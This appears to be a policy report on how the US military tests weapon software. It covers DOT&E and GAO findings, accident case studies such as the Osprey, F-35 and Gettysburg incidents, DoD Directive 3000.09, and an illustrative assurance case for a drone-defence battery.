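DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026) says that live tests of every combat scenario are "simply not feasible" and that simulation can extend them. But DOT&E wants testers to validate simulations continuously by comparing them statistically with physical tests. This is sensible, because more simulation runs do little to make up for having few such comparisons. In 2020, DOT&E warned that without flight data the JSE could mislead the people deciding whether to buy the aircraft.

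According to DOT&E's chapter on test resources, rival powers develop weapons faster than the Pentagon develops validated, detailed models of them. Recent programmes for electronic warfare on ships had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated. DOT&E recommends building simulated ranges that can run the real hardware and software of autonomous systems in realistic conditions.

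Testers cannot run these simulations unless the developer gives them the software. A December 2025 GAO report examined whether Pentagon policies provided for testers' access to digital twins, which are virtual copies of a weapon that engineers keep matched to the real one. The general testing policies did not specify whether testers should have access, and the digital engineering policy included no process for obtaining it. GAO made 13 recommendations on this and other aspects of testing. The Pentagon fully accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. Air Force and Navy officials also said that testers depend on individual weapon programmes for money, so a programme with a small budget may not pay for digital tools.

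Live test data may become scarcer too. The Navy uses tests on a remotely controlled former destroyer to check its simulations of ship defences, because it can expose the ship to incoming missiles without risking a crew. GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026) found that the Navy had no clear plan to replace the ageing ship. If the Navy retires it without a replacement, it could keep running its simulations but would have less evidence that they were still accurate.

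Someone must also have time to examine that evidence. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (June 2026) found that staff cuts in 2025 had reduced DOT&E's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

### Which interactions simulation can find

The table applies these limits to the battery. Its middle column assumes the testers can run millions of encounters in software and a few tens of thousands on a laboratory copy with real processors.

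| Interaction | How well simulation finds it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rare combination of conditions that the models represent correctly | Well | A missing reply on high ground, with the two heights calculated separately |
| Rare sequence of events under known rules | Well | The radar renumbers a track just after the operator presses stop |
| Timing differences between real processors | Poorly in software, better on the laboratory copy | A cancellation overtakes an authorisation on a busy network |
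| Physical effects that the models only approximate | Poorly | A banking wing blocks the aerial and also confuses the camera |
| Responses of people and enemies | Poorly | A tired operator trusts the display, or an enemy copies a friendly flight path |
| A connection that the simulation leaves out | Not at all | The battery's own radio interferes with its interrogator |
| A mistake that the simulation shares with the weapon's designers | Not at all | Both heights come from the same number |

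Engineers can extend a simulation to cover interactions it previously left out. For example, once they measure how the battery's radio affects its interrogator, they can add the effect to the simulation and combine it with everything else it models in millions of runs. But they have to make that measurement on real equipment.

The testers therefore shouldn't spend many of their 60 live trials repeating conditions that the simulation already models well. They would learn more from conditions it models poorly or leaves out, such as running every transmitter at once. They should record the system's internal measurements as well as its decisions, since a small unexplained difference from the simulation may be the only visible sign of a fault that is dangerous under other conditions.

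## What operational tests of weapon software have caught and missed

An operational test can include tired operators, inventive enemies and several transmitters working at once, all of which are hard to simulate. Ordinary troops use equipment close to the production version, while other troops play an enemy who is trying to win. For the drone-defence battery, the testers would choose an unfamiliar site, give the battery to a crew fresh from the normal training course, and have an opposing team fly drones at it for several days among friendly traffic.

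DOT&E describes how the F-35's testers build up to their final missions gradually. They check new functions in small, tightly controlled flights, often with unfinished software. They also hold trials within large military exercises to see how the aircraft works with other types. For the final missions, they normally fly the version that front-line units will receive, and vary the number and type of threats.

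### Why realistic conditions expose more interactions

Operational tests expose software to real conditions that engineers may not think to reproduce in a laboratory. When the Army tested a new radar warning receiver on two Apache helicopters, the crews flew near Los Angeles as well as against simulated threats on a test range, because a city fills the air with radio signals. Many US headquarters use the command-and-control system GCCS-J, but its laboratory cannot reproduce how each one has set up its copy, so testers plan further tests at individual sites after each release.

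Realistic workload also makes several unusual conditions more common at the same time. Suppose a faulty interrogator, a failed data link and an operator who has only just come on shift each occur in one of the battery's encounters in 20. If the three are independent, they coincide in one encounter in 8,000, and 60 trials have less than a 1 per cent chance of including all three together. A week of sustained attacks might make each condition five times as common, because crews postpone repairs, jamming disrupts the link and shifts get shorter. The three would then coincide in one encounter in 64, and the chance of seeing them together in 60 trials would rise to 61 per cent.

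The main weakness of operational tests is that they contain few events. The Army did not fly enough hours with its radar warning receiver to assess reliability on longer missions. By the time of DOT&E's March 2026 report, testers had fired one new version of the Sidewinder air-to-air missile once and flown it attached to an aircraft four times. The F-35's initial operational test had roughly 150 mission trials, including those in the Joint Simulation Environment. Even if none had failed, the trials would have ruled out only failure rates above about 2 per cent per trial.

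Operational tests mainly catch faults that appear at least once every few dozen missions, plus those caused by rarer combinations that the testers stage on purpose.

### Regressions in F-35 software

In February 2024 the F-35's operational testers stopped testing software version 30R08 because it had critical deficiencies and was too unstable. They allowed limited testing to resume in October 2024, and the full mission tests began in September 2025. Between those dates, they wrote 17 deficiency reports on 30R08, six of them in the most severe category. Many concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions. DOT&E took this as a sign that the programme had not tested well enough how new code worked with old code.

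| Software release | Test versions planned | Test versions needed | Planned date | Actual date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30R06 | 4 | 7 | April 2021 | September 2021 |
| 30R07 | 3 | 8 | May 2022 | May 2022 |
| 30R08 | 3 | At least 13 | March 2023 | Not released by September 2025 |

The 30R07 release came out on time but lacked some planned functions. The latest test version of 30R08 was more stable, but DOT&E still had too little data to judge how well the aircraft would perform in combat with it.

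These tests kept bad software away from front-line units because the faults showed up within a modest number of flights. The testers would probably have missed a new fault that caused trouble once in 10,000 missions, and each of the 13 versions could have introduced one.

Even frequent failures can go unrecorded. F-35 pilots sometimes have to restart the aircraft's mission systems in flight, which could be disastrous in combat. The maintenance system cannot log these restarts automatically, and pilots have tended not to report them, so the official reliability figures leave many out. DOT&E wants the replacement system to record them.

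The F-35's newer computers have entered service with even less evidence. Their software was so unstable that the programme disabled some combat functions that older F-35s already had. The US services then began accepting the aircraft. By the end of September 2025, the services had received 158 F-35s with the new computers, but testers had not completed any formal operational test of that configuration.

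### Problems between ships, companies and simulators

Aegis is the combat system that connects the radars and missiles on US cruisers and destroyers. The Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) combines radar and friend-or-foe readings from several ships and aircraft into shared tracks. In March 2025 the cruiser Chosin and the destroyer Mustin ran tracking exercises together, and both Aegis and CEC performed worse than they should have. Mechanical and electrical problems aboard Chosin then cut the test short.

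DOT&E's public report does not describe the faults or any repair, and DOT&E says the data were insufficient to judge either system's effectiveness. It also says that tests keep finding unstable software in the Aegis display system and the ships' main radar, and it repeats the previous year's recommendation to correct it. The Navy declared CEC fully operational in 2005 and now expects to finish testing the current versions in fiscal 2028. It had also planned to test CEC aboard the carrier Gerald R. Ford in 2025, but the carrier needed unexpected maintenance and had other duties.

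The Army's new air-defence network lets Patriot and other radars and launchers share one command system. Its operational test began late, in June 2025, because the simulated threats were not realistic enough. The programme could not fully correct them, so DOT&E postponed its verdict on the network's effectiveness until at least early 2026. The test plan includes laboratory runs with the real hardware and software, sustained live air operations and one missile flight test. One missile launch can reveal so little that the verdict depends heavily on the laboratory runs, and therefore on the simulated threats.

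The US Navy's less formal drone-boat trials in 2025 exposed failures in how one company's boats worked with another's software. In August, Reuters reported that one boat had stalled off California in July, and that a second boat struck it and flew over its deck while officials were trying to correct a software fault. Weeks earlier, a boat under tow had suddenly accelerated, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the water. Reuters' sources blamed both software and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and separately supplied autonomy software. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that had bought technology for the programme, paused its contract with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers. Two accidents within weeks suggest that these faults were common, and trials are well suited to finding common faults.

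### The Osprey crash of December 2000

The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. It finished its main operational evaluation in the summer of 2000. On 11 December that year an Osprey crashed in North Carolina, killing four Marines.

Marine Corps investigators found that a bundle of wires had worn through a hydraulic line in the left engine housing. The line burst as the pilots prepared to land. A warning light came on, and the pilots pressed a button to reset the flight controls, as instructed. A software error then made the rotors' thrust change sharply. The leak had left less hydraulic power on one side, so the two rotors responded at different speeds. The pilots pressed the button at least eight times in about 20 seconds, each time repeating the disturbance, until the aircraft stalled. The investigators judged that the hydraulic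 failure would not normally have caused an accident by itself.

The software failure required only two conditions, a particular hydraulic leak and a press of the reset button. It was fatal because the aircraft was flying low. The two conditions were bound to occur together, because the instructions told pilots to press the button when the warning light came on. Engineers could have reproduced both on the ground by cutting the hydraulic pressure and pressing the button. The operational evaluation would have included this combination only if a line had happened to burst in the same place. Mechanics had found similar wear on other Ospreys, so the leak was foreseeable, but nobody appears to have known about the software error.

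### The F-35 crash in Utah

On 19 October 2022, four F-35As were returning to Hill Air Force Base in Utah. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2023), the airfield had told pilots to keep further apart because of wake turbulence, the disturbed air behind an aircraft. One pilot received this notice but did not pass it on, so the third aircraft came in about 3,600 feet behind the one ahead instead of the required 9,000.

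Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-35 Crashed Due to Computer Glitch Caused by Turbulence* explains how three seconds of rough air led to the crash. The flight computers rely on sensors on both sides of the aircraft to measure airflow. The disturbed air made the software reject the left-hand readings entirely and the right-hand ones intermittently, and switch to backup sources. With each switch, its estimate of the flight conditions became less accurate. The computers then moved the control surfaces to suit conditions that did not exist, and the aircraft stopped responding to the pilot, who ejected about 200 feet above the ground.

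The F-35 crash in Utah required both flying close behind another aircraft near the ground and a particular pattern of disturbance, which made the software switch between sources in a harmful order. According to Defense News' *Software glitch during turbulence caused Air Force F-35 crash in Utah* (2023), the flight manual allowed landings 3,000 feet apart and gave no larger distance for turbulence. Pilots had presumably landed that close many times, yet investigators knew of no similar failure in 600,000 flight hours. A covering array with "close wake" and "landing" among its factors would have included that pair, but the aircraft would most likely have landed normally in the test.

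If such a failure happens once in 600,000 hours, a test programme of 20,000 flight hours has about a 3 per cent chance of encountering it. The Air Force considered a repeat unlikely, but a single event is weak evidence about the rate. It is consistent with rates from once in about 110,000 hours to once in 24 million.

When investigators replayed the sequence in a simulator, the simulated aircraft went out of control every time. A program that searches in simulation for harmful patterns of sensor readings, as adaptive stress testing does, might have found this pattern before the crash, but only if its designers had let it disturb the air-data sensors on each side separately.

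### The F-35 crash in Alaska

On 28 January 2025 an F-35A took off from Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska at about −18°C. Air Force investigators later found that roughly a third of the hydraulic fluid in parts of its landing gear was water. The water froze, and the nose wheel jammed at an angle.

The pilot spent about 50 minutes on a conference call with engineers from Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer, and twice touched down briefly to try to straighten the wheel. By the second attempt, ice was preventing the main landing gear from extending fully after the aircraft lifted off. Sensors in the gear therefore indicated that the aircraft was still on the ground, so the software switched to the control rules for taxiing. The pilot could not fly the aircraft under those rules and ejected safely. In the Moscow airliner accident, the software had instead treated an aircraft on the runway as still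 in the air.

Three conditions had to coincide: water in the hydraulic fluid, severe cold and a brief touch on the runway. Operational testers had already tested the F-35 in the cold. DOT&E lists a cold-weather deployment in January and February 2018 whose results counted towards the operational test. The aircraft presumably had clean hydraulic fluid, so the test would not have included all three conditions together.

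Testers could have found this problem without thinking of watery fluid. In a simulator, they could have set the sensors to indicate wrongly that the aircraft was on the ground, then observed what it did. One such test covers ice, a broken switch and any other cause of the same false reading.

In April 2024, nine months before the crash, Lockheed warned in a maintenance newsletter that extreme cold could affect these sensors and make the aircraft hard to control. The investigators thought the people on the call would probably have advised against a second touch on the runway if they had consulted that warning.

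### The cruiser that shot down its own side's jet

In December 2024 the cruiser Gettysburg was defending the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against missiles and drones from Yemen's Houthi forces. Late one night its crew mistook returning US jets for Houthi missiles and fired at two of them, destroying one and missing the other by one or two aircraft lengths. Both people in the destroyed jet saw the missile turn towards them and ejected in time. The ship had also targeted a third jet.

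The Navy's investigators found problems with nearly everything that should have identified the jets. The table combines details from TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* and Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

| Safeguard | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Friend-or-foe system | Intermittent faults, including out-of-date readings and readings that did not match CEC's tracks |
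| Link 16, the data link between ships and aircraft | Repeated outages, one of them for about three hours that evening |
| The cruiser's own radar | Reduced coverage until shortly before the firing, because a helicopter was landing |
| Radar aircraft overhead | Problems with its radar |
| Crew's knowledge of friendly flights | Belief that all the friendly aircraft had already landed |
| Other people who could intervene | Ceasefire calls that the crew ignored or did not hear, and no order to stop for almost five minutes |

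The Washington Times (2025) reports that the watch changed while the jets were on their way back, and that the incoming operators did not know the friend-or-foe system was faulty. The Houthis had responded to US air strikes that day sooner than the crew expected, so commanders had reassigned some of the strike aircraft to air defence at short notice.

Even without the change of watch, the list has as many entries as the largest number of conditions NIST has found behind a software failure. But the two counts measure different things, because NIST counted only conditions that all had to hold, whereas accident investigators list everything that contributed. A working friend-or-foe system would probably have prevented the shooting even if every other problem on the list had remained.

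The combinations were also few enough to test. Six safeguards that each either work or fail can combine in only 64 ways, and fewer than ten exercises can cover every combination of any two safeguards. In one of them, the cruiser's crew could practise receiving jets during a mock attack with the friend-or-foe system switched off. Such an exercise needs the cruiser, the carrier and its aircraft in the same place, but Gettysburg had operated with the rest of the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shooting. One of the group's officials told investigators that its joint training had never included more than two days of sailing together, which left no time to try a different approach when something failed.

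Sailors aboard Gettysburg had known for weeks that the friend-or-foe system and Link 16 were unreliable. According to TWZ, they did not report the failures properly, and according to Marine Corps Times, the strike group left the friend-or-foe faults essentially unaddressed. After the shooting, the Navy found a software fault affecting the friend-or-foe system on ships across the fleet. It has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis software. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, admitted he had "failed to effectively assess the total risk" that had built up in the group.

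Three months later, the two-ship exercise with Chosin, a cruiser of the same class, revealed problems in Aegis and CEC. The two cruisers may not have run the same software or had the same fault. Still, the exercise makes it more plausible that a modest test with several ships could have exposed Gettysburg's problem earlier.

### Whether testing could have prevented the accidents

| Accident | Main conditions | Tested beforehand? | Could testers have staged it? | Known beforehand? |
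|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osprey, 2000 | Hydraulic leak, reset button, low height | Apparently not | Yes, on the ground | The wear, but apparently not the software error |
| F-35, Utah | Close wake, low height, harmful pattern of sensor readings | Probably the first two, but not the pattern | Perhaps, with a search in simulation | No |
| F-35, Alaska | Water in the fluid, severe cold, brief touch on the runway | Cold only | Yes, by simulating the false sensor reading | Yes, by the manufacturer |
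| Gettysburg | Faulty friend-or-foe system, crew unaware of it, jets returning during an attack | Apparently not | Yes, with more time at sea together | The faults, but not how common they were |

Only the Utah crash clearly fits the account of a rare interaction that ordinary testing could not be expected to find. Each of the others involved a combination that a few well-chosen tests could have covered.

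Those tests are much easier to choose after an accident. The Osprey had many components that could fail and many buttons that pilots could press. If there were 200 possible failures and 50 possible crew actions, there would be 10,000 pairs, and a team that staged ten pairs a day would need nearly three years. But engineers could have made a far shorter list by pairing each failure only with the actions that the pilots' instructions prescribed for it, and that list would have included the Osprey's fatal pair. If each failure called for three actions, there would be 600 pairs, which the team could stage in 60 days.

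### Ding's argument about how militaries buy software

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Machine Failing* that researchers have looked for the causes of military accidents too late in a weapon's life. Normal accident theory and research on high-reliability organisations both concentrate on what happens after a military starts using a system. Ding focuses instead on the years when contractors design the software, and cites a study of military aviation mishaps in which 70 to 90 per cent of safety-relevant decisions came at the concept stage.

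Military programmes have usually followed a waterfall model, in which officials fix the requirements, a contractor designs and writes the software, and users try it only near the end. Ding identifies three ways this leads to accidents. Designers produce confusing controls because no user has tried them. They also miss dangers that users would have recognised, because they do not know how people will actually operate the system. By the time users report a problem, changing the design is too expensive.

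John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, tested an early control panel for the Patriot air-defence system with users. He recalled that an insect landing on the panel could change its settings. The Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent so much money on it.

Ding's best example is another Patriot failure. In February 1991 a battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 US soldiers. The Patriot's computer counted time in tenths of a second, and it could not store one tenth exactly in binary. According to a 1992 GAO investigation, each count was short by about 95 billionths of a second. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts, so the total error was

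3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels more than 500 metres in that time, so the radar looked for it in the wrong place.

Specialists had already found the error and written a correction, but they had not treated it as urgent because they did not expect soldiers to run the computer for so long without restarting it. The failure needed little more than a long running time, and a four-day test would have revealed it. It came from a lack of contact between the programmers and the soldiers. Ding concludes that this was not a normal accident, since people understood the cause and had a remedy.

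Ding tests the theory on four main cases: the US cruiser Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Patriot batteries hitting friendly aircraft in 2003, the destroyer John McCain colliding with a tanker in 2017, and software used in the 2021 airlift from Kabul. Ten sailors died on the McCain. The Navy at first blamed the crew, but later investigators also found problems with the ship's navigation software. The Kabul airlift, the one success among the four, used software from Kessel Run, an Air Force unit that develops programs in short cycles. Ding argues that this approach reduced the risks.

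The theory explains part of the Gettysburg shooting. Users knew about the friend-or-foe faults, but these were not corrected across the fleet until after the accident. Senior officers later praised the contractors for correcting Aegis software quickly, which suggests that an earlier repair was possible. But in its public summary, the Navy also blames too little joint training and a crew that did not challenge mistakes. Better contact with programmers would not have corrected those problems, which fit the literature on high-reliability organisations better.

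In the Alaska crash, the manufacturer had identified the danger and published a warning, but nobody used it during the emergency, even though the manufacturer's engineers were on the call. In the Utah case, no pilot was known to have experienced the failure before, so there was no warning to pass on. Service pilots had flown the Osprey throughout its operational evaluation without discovering the software error, so it is not obvious that involving them earlier would have helped.

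Ding favours agile development, in which programmers release small changes often and get users' reactions to each. The F-35 programme adopted agile methods, and its operational testers flew interim versions and reported problems directly to the programmers. But 30R08 needed at least 13 versions, and many of its deficiencies were in functions that had previously worked. DOT&E wrote that the programme was failing to meet the expectations of its own agile framework. Frequent releases help only if engineers also check that each change has left the rest of the software working. For an aircraft as complicated as the F-35, that means retesting many of the same interactions every few months.

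Ding also acknowledges that users cannot anticipate every situation in which they will use a system, so the two explanations are compatible. Complexity helps explain why some faults remain after testing, as in Utah, and poor contact between users and developers helps explain why known faults, like the one at Dhahran, go unrepaired. These problems call for different remedies. Even if the drone-defence battery's makers acted on every crew complaint within a day, they could still miss the height fault, because no crew would notice it until the battery fired on a friendly drone.

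### What the public record leaves out

These cases are a biased sample of software failures in weapons. Air forces investigate the loss of a $166 million jet thoroughly and publish much of what they find, but they rarely publish anything about a drone that loses its way on exercise or a missile battery that locks on to a friendly aircraft but does not fire. Much of DOT&E's evidence is classified, including its assessment of Aegis, and the Navy removed many of the investigators' conclusions from the public version of the Gettysburg report. Faults that testers find and engineers repair cause no accidents, so a list of accidents makes testing look worse than it is.

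The sample probably also contains too few obscure interactions, because investigators can explain an accident only if enough evidence survives. In Utah they had flight data, a pilot who survived and a test pilot who had watched from the ground. If a missile or drone with the same kind of fault had crashed into the sea, investigators might have recorded the cause as unknown or blamed a component.

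Hindsight creates the opposite bias. After an accident, investigators search the records for warnings, and in a large fleet they will often find one. Suppose a fleet produces 1,000 warnings a year, each with a one in 1,000 chance of leading to an accident if nobody acts on it. If nobody acted on any of them, the fleet would average about one accident a year, and the warning before each one would look obvious afterwards. But to prevent that accident, managers would have had to act on all 1,000 warnings or find a way to recognise the one that mattered.

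In two of the four accidents, the Alaska crash and the Gettysburg shooting, people clearly knew of an important fault beforehand. Four accidents are too few to estimate reliably how often this happens. Even if they were a random sample, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share would run from about 7 to 93 per cent.

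## Judging the evidence under DoD Directive 3000.09

Officials deciding whether to field a weapon have to judge its software before any accident has shown them where to look. For US weapons with autonomous functions, the main policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (Scharre, 2023) calls it the first major update since 2012, when Scharre led the group that drafted the original. As the legal affairs site Lawfare points out, the directive sets out when a weapon needs extra review and neither bans nor permits any particular type, though many people think it bans some.

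### What testers have to show

The directive requires rigorous verification and validation, and realistic developmental and operational tests. Together with training and doctrine, these must provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as anticipated in realistic conditions against adversaries who change their tactics in response to it. The weapon must also complete each engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator.

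The directive defines failure more broadly than engineers usually do, including operator errors, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. If an enemy drone copied a friendly flight path and the drone-defence battery let it through, that would count as a failure even if the software had no fault. Programmes must minimise failures, which, according to the glossary, means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still carrying out the mission.

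The directive requires testing to include "analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning behaviour that the designers did not expect and that arises when parts work together. This is the closest the directive comes to addressing rare interactions, but it specifies no method. Testers can only analyse behaviour that someone has imagined or seen. They can search for unexpected behaviour with hazard analysis and simulation, then investigate every result they cannot explain, such as a 20-metre difference between two heights on the coastal range.

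After the initial operational test, any change to the weapon requires regression testing, which checks that it has not broken something that used to work. Testers must show that critical safety features have not degraded, using automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible. They must also identify new operating states, and DOT&E can order extra tests of each one. If a change affects which states can follow which, the whole weapon may need another operational test.

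How much testing this involves depends on how finely engineers divide the states. If they give the battery four states (off, searching, tracking and firing), there are only 16 possible transitions, counting a state followed by itself. But a new routine for converting heights would not add a state, so it would not trigger this rule. If they instead give each of the battery's six parts four modes, there are 4,096 states and almost 16.8 million possible transitions. The directive does not specify how finely to divide the states.

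The armed service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for more tests. Moving the battery from the coast to a plateau is such a change. Testers could therefore find the height fault before the battery's first deployment there, but only if someone suspected that the height of the ground might matter.

### How much confidence is sufficient

The directive specifies no failure rate, confidence level or minimum number of trials. So one official could accept 60 failure-free trials of the battery, another could demand 30,000, and both would comply with the directive.

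The directive assigns the job of setting standards. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees standards for developmental testing, safety certification and reliability, as well as research priorities, which include establishing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability". DOT&E oversees standards for operational tests and judges whether the weapons on its oversight list have met them. The department's chief digital and AI officer issues guidance on testing AI. It is unclear whether any of these offices has set a numerical threshold. The inclusion of thresholds among the research priorities suggests that in 2023 the department did not yet know what they should be.

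There are good reasons not to set one number for every weapon. A jammer that wrongly disables a hobbyist's drone does far less harm than a missile that hits an airliner, and the directive says the standard of testing should reflect the possible consequences. But each programme could set its own number, as the battery's did, and publish its reasons before the tests begin. Otherwise officials can decide after the tests that whatever evidence the programme could afford is sufficient.

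### Whether the 2023 text still applies

The directive may have changed since 2023. On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by 3 September, and review it every year after that. The update was still pending on 24 July, according to *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026). It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so testers working in December 2026 should check which version is in force before relying on the 2023 text.

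The memorandum directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to the rapid deployment of AI, but it also requires rigorous testing and defines robustness to include performance outside the intended operating conditions. It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. Those methods might supply some of the standards the directive lacks, although parts of them may be classified.

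Tan wants the update to clarify the directive's terms. Weapons must let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the phrase has no agreed definition. The boundary between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is also unclear in places. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Tan imagines an operator sending a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scatters before they arrive. It is unclear whether the directive would then allow the swarm to hunt for the tanks one by one.

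The battery could face the same problem. If an operator selects a group of ten attacking drones and they scatter among friendly traffic, the controller must work out which tracks belonged to the group. If it wrongly includes a track, it has in effect selected a target that no person chose, even though the engagement was nominally semi-autonomous.

### Senior reviews and exemptions

An autonomous weapon normally needs the approval of senior officials twice.

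| Review | Officials who must approve | What they check about testing |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Plans exist to test the weapon under realistic conditions, to a standard that reflects the possible consequences |
| Before fielding | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, and the vice chairman | Testers have assessed the weapon under such conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly, and monitoring is in place |

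A later version needs new reviews if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from what the officials approved. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver does not cover the directive's testing rules.

These reviews may be rare. In 2019 a spokesperson told the trade publication Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo one under the earlier version of the directive. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that met the criteria, or officials had waived the review.

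The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. It also exempts weapons that defend an occupied site or a crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attacks, provided that an operator supervises them and they target only equipment.

The drone-defence battery qualifies for this last exemption. The programme must document the reasoning before formal development and again before fielding, and the battery must still undergo all required testing. The testing rules apply to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, regardless of how the Pentagon buys them or whether DOT&E oversees them.

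The exemption depends on working supervision. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed so that a person can end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage. A battery with the track-number fault lacks the safeguard that justified its exemption, because the fault can defeat the stop command. Testers should therefore check the stop command before anyone relies on the exemption.

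The exemption also depends on how the army uses the battery. The battery might fire on a civilian light aircraft with people in it, but that risk does not remove the exemption, because the battery is not meant to fire on such aircraft. But if commanders moved the battery to an unoccupied depot, they would need specific approval.

Three senior officials could ask the programme to explain why its evidence is sufficient, although they would be unlikely to notice that two documents measure height differently. An exempt weapon may reach the troops without anyone of that rank asking for that explanation.

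### An assurance case for the battery

Engineers can write down that explanation as an assurance case, a structured argument that connects the evidence about a system to a claim about it. Smaller claims support the main claim, and tests, analyses or other evidence support each smaller claim. The engineers must also state the assumptions behind each step. A reader can then dispute a particular step instead of accepting or rejecting the test reports as a whole.

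The main claim about the battery would be that it fires on friendly or civilian aircraft in fewer than one encounter in 10,000. The claim would have to specify the software version, the kinds of site and the type of enemy. Suppose hazard analysis has found the height and track-number faults, engineers have repaired both, and testers have gathered all the evidence below on the repaired version and seen no failures.

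| Supporting claim | Evidence | What remains unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| The engineers have found and removed the dangerous interactions | STPA of all 12 commands | The share of such interactions that the analysts would find |
| No combination of up to four listed conditions makes the battery fire wrongly | 940 laboratory tests with four-way coverage | Conditions missing from the list, values between those tested, and failures that occur only sometimes |
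| Wrongful engagements are rare enough in simulation | 100 million simulated encounters | How often each condition will arise in combat |
| The simulation and laboratory match the real battery | 40 live trials at several sites, with internal measurements compared | Sites, weather and enemy tactics that the trials did not include |
| The operator can stop a wrongful engagement in time | 20 live trials with weapons locked, in which testers make the controller target a friendly drone | Operators who are tired, or who trust a misleading display |

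This plan stages the 60 live trials to test assumptions on which the rest of the case depends. It would be simpler to sample ordinary encounters and apply the zero-failure formula, which would give a weak limit of one failure in 20 encounters. Staged trials can't support even that limit because they aren't a sample of ordinary encounters.

The operator trials are especially efficient because the testers cause the error instead of waiting for it. If several crews stop all 20 engagements in time, the formula rules out a miss rate above about 14 per cent. An unknown fault as common as the height fault, which arises once in 2,000 encounters, would then cause the battery to fire on a friendly aircraft at most about once in 14,000 encounters, which is within the limit.

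That calculation assumes that operators do as well in the dangerous encounters as in the staged ones, but they may do worse, because a crew on a test range expects something to go wrong. A cause of the fault may also defeat the safeguard. For example, a banking drone can lose its radio reply and disappear from the radar at once, so if the repair to the stop command is imperfect, the command may fail when the crew needs it. Some of the 20 trials should therefore use banking drones.

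The main uncertainty is how far the other kinds of evidence support one another. Suppose the testers are initially 50 per cent sure that the battery has no remaining fault like the height fault. Suppose also that the hazard analysis would catch four out of five such faults, and that the laboratory tests and the simulation would each catch half. If the methods miss faults independently, the chance that a fault escapes all of them is

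0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05

If no method found such a fault, the testers could be about 95 per cent sure, or 1/(1 + 0.05), that none remains. They would not have needed thousands of live trials to reach that figure.

But the methods are probably not independent, because the analysts, the laboratory engineers and the simulation's programmers may all work from the same documents. Suppose no method can detect 15 per cent of such faults, while each method's overall success rate stays the same. The chance that a fault escapes every method then rises to about 16 per cent, and the testers can be only about 86 per cent sure. If the live trials would catch half the faults that escape, the testers can be 93 per cent sure.

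All these catch rates are invented, and a real assurance case would need evidence for them, perhaps from trials with planted faults.

The completed case would be fairly good support for the limited claim that the battery handles the listed conditions safely at sites like those the testers visited. It would not establish a rate of one in 10,000 against an enemy who is looking for weaknesses. Officials could approve the battery for those sites only, pay for more evidence, or openly accept the remaining risk.

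An assurance case can also mislead. The people who write it usually want the weapon approved, so they tend to look for evidence that supports each claim, and a long, orderly document can make a weak argument look strong. The programme can reduce this danger by having an outsider challenge every step of the argument.

### Cuts to the operational test office

DOT&E is the Pentagon office best placed to judge this evidence. Congress created it in 1983, after the M16 rifle malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed tests.

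In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* quotes his memo, which cites an internal review that found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. Hegseth expected the changes to save $300 million a year. The order cut the office's civilian positions from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30 and ended its contractor support.

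Sources disagree about how many weapon programmes the office now oversees. An August 2026 letter to Hegseth, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), reports a fall from 265 to 173. Breaking Defense treats 173 as the number before the office removed 90 programmes. The letter's version seems more likely, since 265 minus 90 is 175, close to the letter's figure. If the letter is right, the number of programmes per civilian employee rose from about 2.5 to nearly six. This ratio is only a rough measure of workload because it includes administrative staff and excludes military staff.

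GAO's June 2026 review found that the remaining staff were overstretched, though it also found that the changes had streamlined some processes. Staff lost access to test data for about two months when work stopped on a support contract, and they had less space in secure facilities to examine classified information. They told GAO that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented operational shortfalls. These staff have an interest in a larger office, but they also know best what they no longer have time to investigate.

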